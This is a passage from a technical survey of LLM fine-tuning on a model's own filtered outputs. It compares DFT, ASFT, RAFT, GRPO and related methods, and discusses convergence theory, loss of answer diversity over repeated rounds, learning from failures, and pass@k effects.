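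DFT does badly when a model has to learn outputs to which it assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a controlled synthetic test, where DFT had a smaller gap between training and test performance but a limited capacity to fit highly complex data.

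### Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning

Token weights make imitation stronger or weaker, but as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) notes, they do not specify where the remaining probability should go. Zhu and colleagues address this with Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which adds the penalty λ · KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) to the DFT loss, usually with λ = 0.05. The penalty is computed over the next-token distribution at each position. This direction of the divergence penalizes the model for abandoning tokens that the starting model used, which DFT encourages it to do. In their tests, it worked better than the reverse direction.

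"Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning" arrives at its penalty by analysing DFT as reward-weighted regression. According to the paper, DFT replaces the target q with one proportional to q(y) · π_θ(y). As training proceeds, this target concentrates on responses to which the model already assigns high probability, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data and drifts from its starting point. On medical questions, the paper reports a much larger KL divergence from the starting model under DFT than under ASFT.

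The drift is real, but Zhu and colleagues' theorem about DFT's lower bound on expected reward does not carry over to filtered fine-tuning. They state that this bound is strictly tighter than the ordinary one whenever the model's probabilities vary across the successful responses. But once the missing constants are restored, no valid bound can be tighter than the ordinary one when a model starts training on its own samples.

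Both teams reran the rival methods. The table gives average scores in per cent. All rows except the fourth use training answers from existing datasets.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary | iw-SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 | – |
| Wu and colleagues: maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 | – |
| Wu and colleagues: maths, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 | – |
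| Wu and colleagues: maths, own accepted samples, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 24.0 | 31.9 | 35.4 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues: medicine, LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 26.0 | 42.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues: code, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

The large gains from iw-SFT and DFT are on maths, with models already specialized in it. Outside maths, iw-SFT was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with LLaMA-2-7B, and DFT was worse than no training. DFT does better on code with stronger models. Wu and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2% to 67.7% on the HumanEval programming test, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 54.9%. Small differences in the table mean little, because the reported scores are inconsistent even within a paper. Wu and colleagues give both 31.6% and 30.7% for DFT in the first test, and Zhu and colleagues give both 26.0% and 29.2%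 for DFT on medicine.

ASFT's advantage also depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, it was about a point ahead of DFT with 10,000 training examples, level with it at 30,000, and about four points ahead at 100,000. On medicine it led at every size, but its lead over DFT shrank from 13 points to two as the data grew.

Drift alone does not explain the medical results. With 10,000 examples, adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 33.4% to 31.0%. Switching to DFT without the penalty also lowered it, but making both changes raised it to 42.0%. DFT without the penalty also improved with more data and overtook ordinary fine-tuning at 100,000 examples, although longer training should have given it more opportunity to drift.

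The penalty adds little training time but requires much more memory. In the medical experiment, ASFT took 0.65 hours on one processor, against 0.52 for ordinary fine-tuning, but used 88 gigabytes of memory instead of 39 because the starting model has to stay loaded. A version that trains only a small set of added weights needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%. iw-SFT took 8.3 hours. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, took 21.6 hours and scored 42.3%, almost the same score as ASFT.

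A developer who repeats the loop must also choose which model to measure the penalty from. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026), a study of repeated self-training, uses the original pretrained model rather than the previous round's model.

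## Repeated rounds: convergence and loss of diversity

Models that train repeatedly on their own successes tend to narrow to a few answers, even though each fit covers every kind of response that passed. The objective does not require this narrowing. With a consistent yes-or-no filter and exact fits, the first round sets the proportions of the accepted responses, and later rounds do not change them. Real loops narrow because they depart from these conditions. Rewards may differ between accepted answers, samples may be too small to contain the rare ones, and sampling and training methods often favour answers that are already common.

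### Why a second exact round changes nothing

In the four-answer example, every sample passes after one exact round, so later rounds remove nothing. A remains five times as common as B, as it was in the starting model.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a similar result for an idealized reinforcement learning step that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The step multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of correct answers do not change.

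An extra round can still help in practice. The previous fit may have stopped short of its target, or the improved model may now solve training problems that previously had no accepted samples.

### Graded and noisy rewards compound

If accepted answers earn different rewards, the differences multiply from round to round. On a single prompt, k exact rounds of reward-weighted regression give

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · R(y)^k

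Suppose that a grader gives B a reward of 1.0, A and C 0.8 each, and the wrong answer D nothing.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Chance that two responses differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 44% |
| 4 | 62% | 30% | 8% | 52% |
| 8 | 43% | 51% | 6% | 55% |
| 16 | 12% | 86% | 2% | 24% |
| 24 | 2% | 97% | 0.3% | 5% |

The ratio of B to A grows by 25% every round, and B overtakes A in round eight. Variety rises at first, because B starts out rare and is catching up, and then falls almost to nothing. A developer who measured variety only over the first few rounds would see it rise and have no warning of the later fall.

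The formula also covers a pass/fail filter that can give different results for the same response, with R(y) as the probability that response y passes. If A is a correct but slow program that times out in one run out of five, the loop would almost eliminate it after 24 rounds.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a related loop, in which a user picks one of K generated samples and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking a sample is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. They assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

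((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. If the starting model gives the top-scoring samples some probability, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those samples.

Ferbach and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity. The amount lost depends on how many responses tie for the highest reward. If no two responses tie, only the highest-reward response remains in the limit. With a consistent yes-or-no filter, all accepted responses tie, so they all remain in their original relative proportions.

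### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression converges to an optimal policy under these conditions:

- Rewards are strictly positive and vary continuously with states and actions.
- The sets of possible states and actions are closed and bounded.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- Every update is exact, with no neural network approximating it.

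When several actions are tied for best, the theorem guarantees that together they receive all the probability. It does not determine how the probability is divided among them, so it does not guarantee that the policy stays diverse. With finitely many states and actions, the gap between the policy's value and the best achievable value eventually shrinks at least geometrically. Convergence can be slower in continuous problems.

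A yes-or-no filter violates the first condition because failures earn zero reward. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) allows zero rewards, as long as the starting policy has some chance of earning a reward from every state. With finitely many states and actions, exact rounds then converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already used. This result settles a question Russo had left open.

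Brun and Sun also count the rounds. For a single decision, such as a choice among complete responses, the expected reward comes within ε of the best possible after at most

log( (1 − m) / (m ε) ) / log( R₁ / R₂ )

rounds, rounded up. Here m is the starting probability of the best responses, R₁ is their reward and R₂ is the next-highest reward, with all rewards between 0 and 1. In the graded example m is 0.06 and R₁/R₂ is 1.25, so the bound for ε = 0.01 is 33 rounds. The exact calculation gives 21. As R₂ approaches R₁ the bound grows without limit, so Brun and Sun add an alternative of log(1/m)/ε rounds, which does not depend on the gap between the rewards. In the example it comes to about 280.

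For problems with many decisions and discounted future rewards, the bound is proportional to (1/ε)^p, where p can be very large. Brun and Sun's formula gives a p of about 98 for a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting policy whose best action in the worst state is worth half the maximum. A bound that large is almost useless for estimating how long a real run would take. Brun and Sun point out that a developer who knew the rewards in a single-decision problem could solve it in one step by choosing the best action. They regard the slow convergence as partly an advantage, because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

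Neither proof allows for a limited number of samples, which can remove good answers permanently.

### Small samples lose answers by chance

Suppose the developer starts from the exact first-round policy and refits on n accepted samples per round, and the model reproduces the frequencies in those samples exactly. Each new response then copies one of the n samples, and two responses copy the same one with probability 1/n. The expected probability that two responses differ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n in every round. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the same rate for models that train only on a finite sample of their own output.

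Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a small population. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that a simple model of word frequencies follows it exactly when each version trains on text from the last. An item with share μ is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − μ)^n. For answer B, which has a share of 0.15 after the first round, the numbers are:

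| Accepted samples per round | Chance that B is missing from a given round's sample | Variety left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 24% |
| 16 | 7% | 72% |
| 64 | 0.003% | 92% |

The values in the middle column hold as long as B keeps its share of 0.15. If B is missing from one round's training data, the refitted model gives it a probability of zero, and no later round can sample it again.

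Drift doesn't change the expected share of any answer, so the probability that an answer eventually takes over equals its starting share. On a large set of prompts like this one, the model would end up always answering A on 75% of them, B on 15% and the shortcut C on 10%. Averaged over the dataset, the shortcut's share would still be 10% and the pass rate still 100%, so neither figure would show that the model now had only one answer to each prompt.

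Real networks do not copy samples this faithfully. A model trained on thousands of prompts can learn how often a method occurs from many similar problems, which slows the drift unless the model memorizes individual solutions. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measures how far trained networks depart from pure copying and concludes that Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias describes them well.

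Huang, Yan and colleagues show that sampling noise also reduces variety when training takes many small steps. They study a model that trains on its own samples and gives every response a reward of 1, as in later rounds once every response passes the filter. The average change in the parameters is zero, but expected entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, falls. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each possible update. The same result holds if every response gets a reward of −1, even though this penalizes common answers most often. In their experiment, entropy also fell with this negative reward, through occasional large drops.

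### Low temperature and shared parameters

Drift is random, but some common practices consistently push the model towards the most frequent answer. One is sampling at a low temperature, which makes likely responses more likely. If we treat each response as a single choice, sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then normalizes. At T = 0.7, the odds of response A against response B go from 5:1 to 10:1 in the first round, 27:1 in the second and 109:1 in the third. Real samplers apply the temperature to each token, so the exact numbers differ, but the effect compounds in the same way. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids it.

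Shared parameters can have a similar effect. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When two solutions to a problem used the same method, their gradients were usually well aligned, so training on one would also raise the probability of the other. Solutions with different methods had weakly aligned or opposed gradients. Training therefore reinforces a method that supplies most of the accepted solutions through all of those solutions, while a rare method gets little reinforcement and may become less probable. The paper is about policy gradients, but the measurement is also relevant to fine-tuning, which uses the same gradients of log-probabilities.

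### Experiments with self-training

Early results from repeated filtered fine-tuning were mixed. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM kept improving maths accuracy over several rounds, but on programming most of the gain came in the first round and later rounds made test performance worse. Lost variety could explain that decline, but so could overfitting to the small set of programming problems. *B-STaR* (2024) reported that a model's sampled solutions became less varied over successive rounds, and proposed adjusting the sampling temperature and reward cutoff in each round to counter this.

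A more recent experiment found signs of narrowing after a single round. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct programs for hard problems it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four ordinary samples per problem, the share of similar test problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, while the share solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. With 64 samples per problem, pass@1 reached 1.0% and pass@64 was almost unchanged at 21.5%. The changes are small but in the direction the drift argument predicts.

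The clearest demonstration of repeated filtering is by Ferbach and colleagues, who trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theory predicts. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was not tied to a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven.

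Studies that train models on their own output without checking correctness are also relevant here, because a consistent filter has little left to remove after the first good round. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations at different sampling temperatures. Every measure of word variety fell at a temperature of 0.70 and rose at 1.25, but at 1 the measures disagreed. In samples of 13,000 words at that temperature, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, but the chance that two randomly chosen words matched had fallen by almost half. The model had lost rare words and also used its most common words less, so a single diversity score could have shown either a loss or a gain.

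Software can also make collapse look faster than it is. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one case to vLLM, a program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, vLLM gave every request in a batch the same random draws and repeated them in every generation. Fine-tuning then reinforced whichever phrases those draws happened to select. After three generations, every sample from a small StableLM model began with the same phrase. Sampling from the same weights with a separate seed for each request restored most of the variety, but 46% of samples still began with that phrase. In chains that never reused the draws, five models drifted slowly and three became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high.

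### Collapse under policy gradients

Research on policy gradients offers a different explanation for lost diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings specify a target with most of its probability on one kind of answer. An algorithm that optimized such an objective perfectly would still collapse. They start from the same formula as the EM account, π* ∝ π_0 exp(r/β), and compare two responses:

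π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_0(A) / π_0(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

A weak penalty magnifies differences in reward. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds stay as they were in the starting model for any value of β.

The two accounts give the same target for equally rewarded answers, with A and B kept at 5:1. In this case, GX-Chen and colleagues use "collapse" for an imbalance inherited from the starting model. This imbalance can be extreme for long texts. If every token of one 500-token solution is 2% more likely than the matching token of another, the first solution is about 20,000 times as likely as the second. An exact round of filtered fine-tuning preserves that ratio too.

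The methods change the model differently during training. Suppose the four-answer example is trained with plain policy gradients, using one adjustable score per kind of response, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. When the pass rate reaches 99%, the model gives A 96% of the time, B 2% and C 1%. The odds of A against B have risen from 5:1 to 48:1, although both earn the same reward. Policy gradients reinforce whatever is already common, while filtered fine-tuning on a fixed batch pulls the model back to the proportions in the data. A KL penalty would also bring the odds back to 5:1 if training ran to convergence.

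*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-return objective and describes KL regularization as only opposing it. This explanation is convincing when one answer scores higher than the rest, but when several tie, every mixture of them has the same expected return, so the objective alone cannot explain why training settles on one.

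Experiments confirm that diversity often falls. As *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers frequently lowers pass@k while raising pass@1. Huang, Xu and Li report a more serious failure in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, the related algorithms DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO plus either of two divergence penalties. In all five set-ups, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. When prompted to use other methods, the collapsed models were increasingly unable to do so.

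Huang, Xu and Li explain the drop with two theorems. Under certain assumptions about learning rate and response length, training concentrates nearly all the probability on one strategy, but good accuracy across varied problems requires several. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this if one strategy's reward exceeds the next highest by enough relative to β. That result agrees with the formula above but does not cover strategies with equal rewards. In the EM theory, an exact round cannot lower the pass rate, so the sudden loss of accuracy is weak evidence about filtered fine-tuning.

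### Remedies

Deduplication counteracts the loss of rare answers. In the earlier example, which kept one response of each accepted kind from every batch of ten, the first round moved the shares of A, B and C to 55%, 26% and 19%. A second round would move them to 35%, 34% and 31%. This keeps B from disappearing, but it also makes the shortcut almost as common as the best-known correct method. A developer who flattens the distribution therefore needs a filter that separates good rare answers from bad ones.

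For reinforcement learning, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy with the same strength and weakness. Their method, MARA, raises the reward of good responses that the starting model rarely gives, until the target makes all good responses equally likely. With β = 0.1, it would add 0.16 to the reward for B and 0.20 to the reward for the shortcut. The researchers report greater diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

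Developers can also change how they sample. Gurung and colleagues asked the model for several different approaches to each problem, either as a list (verbalized sampling) or as paths through a tree of decisions (which they call GROOT). The model then wrote a solution for each approach, and they left the instruction to use that approach out of the fine-tuning data. The table shows results on the hard problems, with four samples per training problem unless stated otherwise.

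| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary samples | 0.7% | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| Ordinary, 64 samples | 1.0% | 6.3% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary, 64 samples, temperature 1.5 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| GROOT | 3.5% | 14.1% | 30.5% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1% | 14.3% | 30.2% |

Four varied samples per problem did much better than 64 ordinary ones, and raising the temperature recovered only a small part of the difference. Varied approaches also yielded more correct programs at the same budget, but that cannot be the main reason for the gain, because training only on the incorrect programs from verbalized sampling still raised pass@64 to 29.1%. The experiment covers a single round, so it does not show whether the advantage would last through several.

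Selecting for variety after sampling may also work. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over six generations, with no test of correctness. Each generation wrote 80 documents, 40 of which became training data. Compared with random selection, choosing the documents with the least internal repetition left the final model with 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary. Choosing documents by the model's own uncertainty made no significant difference to either measure. Each condition had only one chain of models, so the results do not show how much chains would vary. Mitchell suggests also using deduplication, which removes copies between documents but not repetition within them.

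Keeping old data is the most direct protection against drift. The table extends the calculation with four accepted samples per round and shows how much of the original variety remains on average. "Original solutions" means a fixed set of solutions with the same proportions of A, B and C as the first exact round.

| Training data in each round | After one round | After five rounds | In the long run |
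|---|---|---|---|
| The four new samples | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| All accepted samples so far | 75% | 67% | 64% |
| New samples and original solutions, half each | 94% | 92% | 92% |

Accumulating samples works because each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its random fluctuations matter less. Including the original solutions in each round works better, because they pull the proportions back towards the starting point.

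Mixing in original data also limits how much rewards compound. Ferbach and colleagues repeated their confidence experiment with two thirds real images and one third selected ones. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose before levelling off. They prove that when users pick one of every K samples, the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference data stays bounded for any number of rounds if the selected samples make up less than 1/K of the mixture. If users pick one image in four and the selected images make up a fifth of the mixture, the divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats.

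For reinforcement learning, Huang, Xu and Li generate several candidate methods for each problem in advance, train on solutions that start from each one, and add a penalty that keeps any single method from dominating. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over other approaches on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi. Huang, Yan and colleagues instead penalize only changes in the relative probabilities of the correct answers, so the pass rate can rise freely while the 5:1 odds stay the same.

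## Solutions never sampled and failures thrown away

Filtered fine-tuning learns only from responses that the model sampled and the filter accepted. A solution that the model never samples has no influence on training, however good it is. Failed responses have no influence either, and on a hard prompt they may be all the model produces. Neither problem is visible in the exact rounds of the EM theory, because they assume unlimited samples and a perfect fit.

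### Why rare solutions stay rare

An exact round multiplies the probability of every accepted response by 1/p, so a response that starts at zero probability stays there. The convergence theorem of Brun and Sun therefore guarantees convergence only to the best policy within the starting policy's support. If the starting policy has no chance of reward from some state, they delete that state and treat any path into it as the end of the episode, so repeated rounds never improve the policy there.

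Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, although some samplers do so by cutting off the least likely tokens. Tiny probabilities are a more common obstacle. In the exact theory, they increase the number of rounds surprisingly little. Brun and Sun's bound is 33 rounds in the graded example, where the best response starts at 6%, and it would be only 83 if that response started at one in a million. But with real samples, a developer would then need about a million draws to see the response once.

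For a prompt with pass rate p, the first success takes 1/p samples on average, and the chance that N samples contain no success is (1 − p)^N.

| Pass rate | No success in 16 samples | No success in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 97% |

A prompt with no accepted sample adds nothing to the training set, so it contributes no gradient. Training on other prompts can still change its pass rate, because the parameters are shared, and may lower it.

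Even a rare choice that the model does sample may grow slowly. Suppose a token has probability δ and a developer wants to raise it to s. The chi-squared divergence from the old policy is then at least (s − δ)² / (δ(1 − δ)), so with a fixed budget ε the highest reachable probability is

s = δ + √( ε δ (1 − δ) )

For small δ, this ceiling is of order √δ, by a lemma of Russo. A token a hundred times rarer than another therefore has a ceiling about ten times lower. Under a fixed limit on KL(π ‖ π_0), the ceiling falls only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ).

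Filtered fine-tuning can raise the probability of a rare solution only a little when the common choices already work fairly well. Suppose the usual way to start a proof leads to a correct answer half the time, while a rare opening with probability 0.0001 always does. One round of filtering, with the model fitted exactly to the responses that pass, doubles the rare opening's probability to 0.0002. Every response then passes, so the rare opening has no further advantage and its probability stops rising. This is harmless if the fit is exact, but in practice the common opening will still fail sometimes, and the better opening will be too rare to help.

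### RAFT against GRPO

Filtering discards failed samples, so the training set doesn't show the model what to avoid. This wouldn't matter if the model fit the filtered data exactly, because the probability of the wrong answer D would fall to zero even though D never appears in the training set, but real fits are inexact. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that correct examples did little to lower the likelihood of plausible wrong answers. Training on wrong answers as negative examples did lower it, and near-misses had the most effect.

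Policy gradient methods with a baseline learn from both correct and incorrect responses. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. The experiments trained two models on prompts from a collection of about 860,000 maths problems, with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses to each. The paper's version of RAFT keeps all the correct responses to a prompt instead of one. RAFT++ also trains only on correct responses, but adds importance weights, with clipping, to correct for samples generated before the latest model updates. The table gives average accuracy over three maths benchmarks. PPO, an older policy gradient method, learns its baseline with a second network.

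| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE, mixed groups only | yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 and 2.5 points, but RAFT++ closed most of that gap without training on any failed samples. Most of RAFT's disadvantage here therefore came from how it reused samples. RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed as its entropy collapsed, and GRPO overtook it.

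The method in the last row of the table discards every prompt whose four responses were all right or all wrong. When Xiong and colleagues removed the two groups separately, dropping the all-wrong prompts produced most of the gain in training reward. They credit most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to the fact that it ignores all-wrong prompts automatically, and found that dividing by the standard deviation hardly mattered.

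RAFT in these runs drew new samples at every iteration, which makes it closer to a policy gradient than the usual practice of fitting one large batch. The runs therefore test learning from successes alone under favourable conditions.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, came to a harsher conclusion using smaller models, 1,800 training problems from GSM8K and eight responses per problem. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set. "GRPO, successes only" sets every negative weight to zero.

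| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.5% | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| RAFT | 14.1% | 67.0% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, successes only | 35.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| GRPO | 50.9% | 71.0% | 43.0% |

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. Their results for the smallest model support this strongly, but those for the other two hardly do. The smallest model's collapse may have another cause. The reward included 0.1 points for correct formatting, and RAFT kept the top-ranked response to each problem. If all eight answers were wrong, RAFT trained on a well-formatted wrong one. The successes-only version of GRPO could do the same. A weak model gets all eight answers wrong more often, so this would affect it most. A filter that accepts only correct answers would avoid this problem.

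### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight responses per problem. They updated the model using either only the correct responses or only the incorrect ones.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
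|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, successes at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The model that never trained on a correct answer gained almost as much on MATH at pass@1 as GRPO did, and its pass@256 did not fall. The model that trained only on correct answers lost almost six points at pass@256. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the pass@256 scores range only from 13 problems solved to 17. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. Penalizing failures raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, nearly the 94.5% it reaches with thinking on, while rewarding successes brought no improvement.

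This is puzzling at first, because on average the two signals are the same. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over the model's own samples is zero, so with rewards of 1 and 0

E_{y∼π_θ}[ R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) ] = − E_{y∼π_θ}[ (1 − R(y)) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

Raising the probability of successes moves the model in the same direction as lowering the probability of failures, if the model draws enough fresh samples. The difference between the two methods must come from small samples, taking several steps per batch, or implementation details.

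Zhu and colleagues' analysis of single updates shows how small samples could make a model lose a correct answer. Rewarding one correct response lowers the scores of all the others, including correct ones. Penalizing a wrong response raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. In the four-answer example, eight samples contain no B 61% of the time. In those batches, training on successes pushes B down, while training on failures pushes it up. The two methods' updates agree on average over many batches, but a run can lose B before the updates average out.

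The noise also depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01, 96% of groups of four contain only failures. Each such group lowers the probability of the four wrong answers the model happened to write, and most of these changes cancel over time. The occasional success carries the same average signal with much less noise. At a pass rate of 0.99, failures are the less noisy signal. This may explain why failures helped Zhu and colleagues' model, which already solved 63% of MATH problems, while all-wrong prompts harmed Xiong and colleagues' LLaMA model, which started at 13%.

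### Why failures can destabilize training

The equality between the two signals holds only for fresh samples. On a fixed batch, failures are dangerous, as Le Roux and colleagues explain. Let μ be the policy that produced the batch. With rewards of +1 and −1, repeated REINFORCE steps on it maximize

Σ_{successes} μ(y) log π_θ(y) − Σ_{failures} μ(y) log π_θ(y)

The first sum has a maximum, but the second term grows without limit as the probability of any one failure approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the score of a wrong answer that the model has already stopped giving, and damage the rest of the model in the process. This doesn't happen with fresh samples, because they don't include responses the model no longer gives.

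Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), keeps the weights of successes unchanged and multiplies each failure's weight by π_θ(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. A failure's weight therefore shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce it. They tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with 16 solutions to each GSM8K training question, in one pass over a fixed batch. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its output had no readable answer. Training on successes alone was stable but ended well below TOPR. Much of that difference came from questions that the model had rarely or never answered correctly.

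Accuracy was highest when successes carried 10–20% of the total weight and fell markedly above 50%. Filtered fine-tuning gives them all of the weight. In a version repeated over multiple rounds, the team drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the batch with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, against 75.4% with uniform sampling. This worked less well in early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce, which fits the argument about noise.

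TOPR also keeps part of the EM guarantee. Its objective equals expected reward at the sampling policy μ, and is a lower bound on expected reward at any other policy that makes no failure more likely than μ does. So if training raises the objective above its value at μ and meets this condition, expected reward must also have risen.

### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

If training can only reweight what a model already samples, it should make the model more reliable without letting it solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued this for policy gradients in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt (pass@1), but the original models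 overtook them when the number of attempts was large. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

Two further checks supported their reading. The original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. It also assigned high likelihood to the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems. Lucky guesses explained little of the result. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the original model ever got right, 24 of 25 had at least one response with valid reasoning. The trained model's lower entropy explained only part of the gap between the models, because raising its temperature to match the original's entropy did not close the gap.

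In one reply, which concerns measurement, Yang (2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used (*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*). Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. None did after correction for multiple tests. The results depended heavily on the limit on response length, because a response that is cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model was cut off in 30.6% of its responses and its trained version in 12.2%. That pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens but a clear one at 32,000.

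On 1,060 new problems with the longer limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their original model somewhere between 10 and 65 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss in two 7-billion-parameter models. So the effect is real in some models, but published curves are weak evidence of it.

Yang also found that the loss was concentrated in a few problems. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Performance on hard problems improved on average, but on about 2–3% of the problems that the original model could solve, the trained model got stuck repeating a single wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

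Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved.

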